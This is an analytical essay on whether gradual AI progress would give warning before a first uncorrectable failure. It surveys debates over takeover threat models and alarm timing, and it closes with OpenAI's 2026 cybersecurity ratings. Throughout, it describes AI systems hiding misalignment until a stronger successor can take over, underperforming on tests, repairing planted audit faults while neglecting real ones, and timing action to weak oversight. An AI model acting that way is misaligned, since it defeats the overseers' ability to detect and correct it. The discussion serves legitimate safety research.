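Researchers can learn from unauthorised actions like those of 2026 because people could still stop the agents and study what had happened. The dispute over warning is about how far those lessons would apply to the first system whose failure nobody could correct.

### The first critical try

A critical try is an attempt to make an AI safe where people could not correct a failure. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that people are not on course to solve the problem in time on the first critical try. He doesn't claim that human science could not solve it given 100 years and unlimited retries.

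*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the two sides of this point "before" and "after". People can observe and learn from a failure that happens before the point, but a failure after it kills them. Defenders of the book compare an AI system to a general who gets one more soldier every day. His army grows gradually, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. All the evidence of his loyalty comes from a time when a coup would have failed, so the treacherous turn described earlier remains possible.

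The dispute mixes three questions: how quickly AI goes from clearly too weak to take over to clearly strong enough, how much people can learn about stronger systems by testing weaker ones, and whether people could recover from a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that people couldn't recover and that tests of weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones, but it doesn't require fast progress. If the general got one soldier a week, the coup would come later, but his past loyalty would be no better as evidence of what he would do once he had enough soldiers.

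Irreversibility is the easiest of the three to defend, because if people ever build systems that could take over permanently, one of those systems has to be the first. But there may be no clear line between systems that could defeat humanity and systems that couldn't, because people can keep making a takeover harder. *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of the book, lists this as one of the more serious objections.

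Suppose three successive systems would have a 1%, 3% and 10% chance of succeeding if they tried to take over. If all three tried, there would be an 86% chance that they all failed, which would give people three clear warnings. If all three waited for a stronger successor, people would get none. Gradual progress therefore gives this kind of warning only if some systems act before they are likely to succeed.

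### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they can't yet meet. They could make progress on both before the critical try. Christiano also expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises, so no method has to carry over from a weak system to a very strong one in one step.

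But Christiano doesn't expect a clear alarm. He thinks companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it first. He also sees a good chance of an abrupt "coup" by AI systems that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how much researchers could learn in the meantime. He thinks the lack of pressure to use those lessons makes the problem vastly harder for institutions.

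Clara Collier argues in her Asterisk review of the book that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to align a superintelligence. She thinks the book's claim that they get only one depends on later systems being so different that we can't learn anything useful from current ones.

Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover so late that engineers can try to deflect it only once. The engineers would have relevant experience from earlier spacecraft, but their first attempt would still have to work. He thinks the book's position is that present alignment work is insufficient, not irrelevant.

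The asteroid example shows that people can have relevant knowledge before an attempt they can make only once, but not that the attempt would probably fail. If engineers had already deflected 50 smaller asteroids, most people would be fairly optimistic about the next one. Harms needs a separate argument that alignment is too difficult for experience with weaker systems to be enough.

Replying to Harms, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion. She still thinks it depends on a radical gap between the first dangerous system and those before it. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable thinks for 16 hours overnight, finds a way around its training and starts planning an escape. One of Harms's supporters answered that Sable's abilities differ from those of current models only in degree. Collier asked why studying the failures of current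 models wouldn't then help to contain Sable.

Collier's question is a good one, because the more closely Sable resembles earlier models, the more useful evidence those models should provide. But a difference of degree can still defeat a safeguard. A lock that stops a thief with 100 guesses may not stop one with a million. Collier thinks gradual progress means we *might* be fine. She agrees that building superintelligence would be unacceptably risky, and objects mainly to the book's near-certainty.

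Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, has a similar objection. His review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), recommends the book to general readers but says that it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered. He also pressed Yudkowsky on a dragon story that Yudkowsky had used to argue that huge problems would remain however gradually AI improved. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Shlegeris complaining that people defending the story kept switching between claiming that some problem will appear and claiming that it would appear even if progress were gradual.

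The second claim depends on what researchers would see as AI progressed gradually. They may have no chance to study a strange behaviour beforehand if it appears only in the strongest system, but better testing could provide the warning if a weaker system would have shown the behaviour under closer inspection. We can't tell which of these is true just from the fact that one system will be the first able to take over.

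### Many failures or a long silence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects many visible failures. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he criticises the book for treating AI as either harmless or superintelligent. AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so he doesn't expect a single moment when they become superhuman. He expects accidents to become more serious as companies give AI longer tasks and more responsibility. If people still lose control, he thinks it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

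In a discussion below his review, Barak imagined people promoting an AI called Bob from intern to manager, then mayor, and finally ruler of the world. For a change in Bob's behavior to come as a complete surprise, every version of Bob would have to hide its aims perfectly, even though each still failed at some other tasks. Barak finds that very unlikely. His argument is strong if Bob must have been plotting since the first, incompetent version, but weaker if the conflict appears late, as in Bostrom's earlier example of an AI that behaved well at first because it hadn't yet thought of anything worse to do.

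A commenter described a harder case, in which misaligned systems are willing to let a stronger successor act for them. Above some capability level $X$, these systems can reliably hide their misalignment, but they can take over only at a much higher level, $Y$. Researchers can then study misaligned systems only below $X$, even though their safety methods have to work up to $Y$. The systems below $X$ may also be a poor guide, because those that are bad at hiding could differ from more capable ones in other ways.

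If $Y$ is 20 points above $X$ on the Epoch Capabilities Index, used here as a rough scale, and progress is 15 points a year, tests would find no misaligned systems for 16 months. Developers could wrongly conclude that they had succeeded in aligning their systems. But Barak expects the tendency to act covertly to be visible well before superintelligence. He doubts that a model would develop covert aims, identify with its successors and wait for them without showing any sign.

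Researchers can test part of this disagreement now. They could develop a safety method on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next two and measure how much worse it performs. Repeated success would support Barak's view that people can learn from a series of smaller steps, while repeated failure would support the pessimists. Neither result would settle what happens once a model is able to take over, since none of the models in the experiment could.

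When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' expectations, one commenter suggested near-zero failure rates on safety tasks that models can already do. Models would almost never delete whole codebases, lie in their written reasoning or refuse harmless requests. The commenter also suggested a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, works. They said neither result was likely to change their overall view, but people could pass or fail both tests before a critical try.

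### Using each generation to align the next

The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In the passage that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, he expects this period to last months or years. People would first align a system slightly below artificial general intelligence. That system would help them align the next one, and both would help with the one after that.

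The plan has the same weakness as the chains of overseers described earlier. If there are ten handovers and each has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. But if people could detect and repair any failure in the first eight, only the last two would have to succeed without correction, and the plan would work about 90% of the time. The calculation supports MacAskill's view if failures are visible while the systems are still weak, and the pessimists' view if flaws remain hidden and pass from one system to the next.

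It is also uncertain whether AI systems could do the necessary research. *The title is reasonable* argues that people already struggle to tell which human research on alignment is useful, so they would find it hard to train or check an AI that does such research. It also argues that an AI doing months of open-ended research would have to keep finding new goals for itself, which could make the AI harder to control. Christiano is more optimistic, because in most fields checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research.

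Speed matters more here than in the argument about the general. If ten handovers took two years, researchers would have about ten weeks for each one, compared with two weeks if the handovers took five months. Helpful AI might do more work in those two weeks than people could in a year, but people would still need time to decide whether to trust the results.

### Continuity that appears only in hindsight

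Gradual progress can warn people only if they are watching the right quantity. In a discussion of the essay on continuity described earlier, one commenter noted that people sometimes see that a process was continuous only after an event has surprised them, when they find another variable that had been rising smoothly beforehand.

Nuclear weapons show that whether progress looks sudden depends on which variable is tracked. AI Impacts says that they brought a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Someone who compared the bombs of 1944 and 1945 on the first measure would have seen an enormous jump, but physicists who had followed neutron counts in Chicago would have been much less surprised.

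AI Impacts also considers whether smooth technical progress could cause a jump in something people care about more directly, such as economic value. For example, a boat might improve gradually but suddenly become much more valuable when it can reach the next island. The group replies that large expected gains attract extra effort. If a gun that fired at 500 metres per second were 100 times as useful as a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend much more to reach that speed. Buyers would also pay much more for the gun, so its value for money might not jump.

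This is a sensible reason to expect smooth progress in goods that people are trying to produce. It applies less well to the ability to escape human control, which companies mostly don't want and which may arise as a by-product of other abilities. No market price would rise in advance, so people couldn't use prices to tell that this ability was close.

The group's historical evidence is somewhat reassuring about jumps in technology itself. The group had verified only about five cases in which one advance brought more than ten years of progress on a natural measure, though the count depends on which measures researchers thought to examine.

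One response is to watch many variables at once. Developers could regularly test models for deception, sabotage and self-replication, and pause when the results begin to rise steeply. This would make them more likely to include the right variable, but it would also cause more false alarms. With 20 independent indicators that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one would go off that year. If people became used to ignoring alarms, adding more indicators could even make them less likely to act on a real one.

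People can also recognise the right variable and still fail to act. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stopped a rubber seal from working properly. The failure was abrupt, but earlier shuttles had returned with damaged seals, and engineers had argued against launching in the cold.

### Slower recovery as a warning

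Some tipping points have a warning sign that people can detect without knowing exactly where the threshold is. In the 2009 review *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how ecosystems, the climate and financial markets can recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down.

Let $y$ be a small departure from a stable state. Near that state,

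$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda y$$

where $\lambda$ is the recovery rate. The system recovers from half of the disturbance in a time of $\ln 2/\lambda$. At the kind of tipping point where a stable state disappears, $\lambda$ falls to zero, so recovery takes longer and longer as the system gets close.

The simple oversight equation from the earlier discussion of tipping points behaves this way. The table uses the same values as before, with human work worth $h = 0.01$, and assumes that one unit of time is a month.

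| Rate at which checks become obsolete, $c$ | Misbehaviour caught | Time to recover from half of a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89% | 1 month |
| 0.20 | 73% | 2 months |
| 0.25 | 58% | 6 months |
| 0.26 | 50% | 35 months |

Suppose an audit team temporarily loses some staff, and the share of misbehaviour it catches falls by one percentage point. The team would regain half of that loss in one month at $c = 0.10$, but would need six months at $c = 0.25$. At the higher value, the share caught would also vary more from month to month, because the effects of one disturbance would remain when the next one arrived. If the disturbances stayed the same size, the variance would be about six times as large at 0.25 as at 0.10.

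A similar warning appears before spread becomes self-sustaining, as the reproduction number $R$ rises towards one. At $R = 0.5$, the expected number of new cases halves every generation. At 0.9, halving takes about seven generations, and at 0.99 it takes 69. Researchers who saw unauthorised behaviour dying out more slowly among groups of agents would therefore have reason to worry, even if it always died out. A related sign in networks is that small clusters grow larger before percolation.

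Long tasks and contests may not show critical slowing down, because they may have no stable state to return to after a disturbance. For long tasks, accuracy per step is a better warning. An AI may also stop cooperating without critical slowing down beforehand, because an agent just below its threshold for defecting cooperates as fully as one far below it.

A system that changes quickly can also pass the tipping point before anyone has measured how fast it recovers. If $c$ rose by 0.01 a month, it would go from 0.20 to 0.26 in six months. At 0.25, a team would need six months just to see oversight recover halfway from one small disturbance. Critical slowing down is most useful as a warning when conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers.

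If auditors tested recovery by introducing a fault, a strategic AI system that recognised the test could repair that fault quickly while neglecting real ones. It might also use the same measurements to work out when oversight was weakest. The signals can be wrong even without deception, as Scheffer and colleagues warned. Variation may rise because outside disturbances have grown, and one extreme event can push a system into another state before any warning appears.

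### How much margin an alarm needs

An alarm is useful only if it goes off early enough. Let $d$ be the distance between the alarm and the threshold, $r$ the rate at which the underlying property grows, and $L$ the response lag. The time left after people have responded is

$$T = \frac{d}{r} - L$$

If $T$ is negative, the response comes too late. The table again assumes progress of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and treats the index as if it were the relevant property.

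| Distance from alarm to threshold | Time until the threshold | With a six-month response | With a three-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 months | 2 months late | 32 months late |
| 10 points | 8 months | 2 months early | 28 months late |
| 20 points | 16 months | 10 months early | 20 months late |
| 45 points | 36 months | 30 months early | Just in time |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on this scale. If a law took three years, the warning would have to come more than 40 points below the threshold, when the dangerous system might still seem very far off.

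The calculation is optimistic in several ways. Developers usually test models one at a time, and a single release once raised the record among reasoning models by about six points. If the last model before such a jump was just below the alarm, the next would be almost six points above it, and nearly five months of warning would be lost. A six-month response would then finish about three months late if the alarm was set 10 points below the threshold.

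Nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose the error in researchers' estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and AI advances by 7.5 points during the six months it takes to respond. An alarm set 10 points below the estimated threshold would be too late about 40% of the time, and one set 20 points below would be too late about 11% of the time. To reduce that chance to 1%, people would need to set the alarm about 31 points below the estimate, which is about two years of progress at that rate.

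Acceleration shortens long warnings the most. If the growth rate started at 15 points a year and doubled every year, AI would cover 10 points in about six and a half months, instead of eight at a constant rate. It would cover 45 points in less than 20 months instead of 36. A government that planned a three-year response based on the constant rate would finish more than a year too late.

An alarm based on misconduct also has to go off before systems learn to hide it. In the example with $X$ and $Y$ 20 points apart, an alarm set 10 points below the threshold would stay silent. An alarm based on ability could still work, unless the systems deliberately performed badly in tests. Christiano thinks training makes this unlikely, because it selects strongly for impressive results. His argument gives some support to alarms based on ability but much less to alarms based on aims, since a system can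 do impressive work while hiding what it would do with more power.

The formula assumes that AI keeps improving while people respond. If developers can pause their work, the ability to stop quickly may help more than a slightly earlier alarm. A developer that stopped within two weeks of an alarm would see its systems advance by only about 0.6 points at the assumed rate, and people could then take much longer to investigate. But every developer close to the threshold would have to stop, and systems already in use could still gain new tools or permissions during the pause.

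### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for dangerous abilities, includes two warning levels for cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI first treated a launch as High when it released that model on 5 February. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, a decision OpenAI announced about seven months later, on 1 September.

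If High was the alarm and Critical the threshold, the warning time $d/r$ was seven months. A company that needed six months to prepare would have had one month to spare, but a law that took three years would have come 29 months too late.

But the seven months don't measure how quickly the underlying ability grew, because High and Critical are policy categories and the dates show only when OpenAI applied them. OpenAI applied High to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so the true interval might have been shorter if that model hadn't really reached the level. It might also have been longer, since an earlier model could have reached High unnoticed. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, so the time between the two precautionary judgements was closer to six months.

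A Critical rating for cybersecurity also isn't the threshold for loss of control. It concerns one kind of ability and doesn't show that a model wants to take over or could do so. OpenAI had time to take some precautions. Reuters reported that in August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, and when it began releasing the model on 3 September, it restricted the most powerful cyber abilities.

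The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, between the two classifications. The agents involved were still in OpenAI's own tests, so restrictions that applied only at release would have come too late to stop them.
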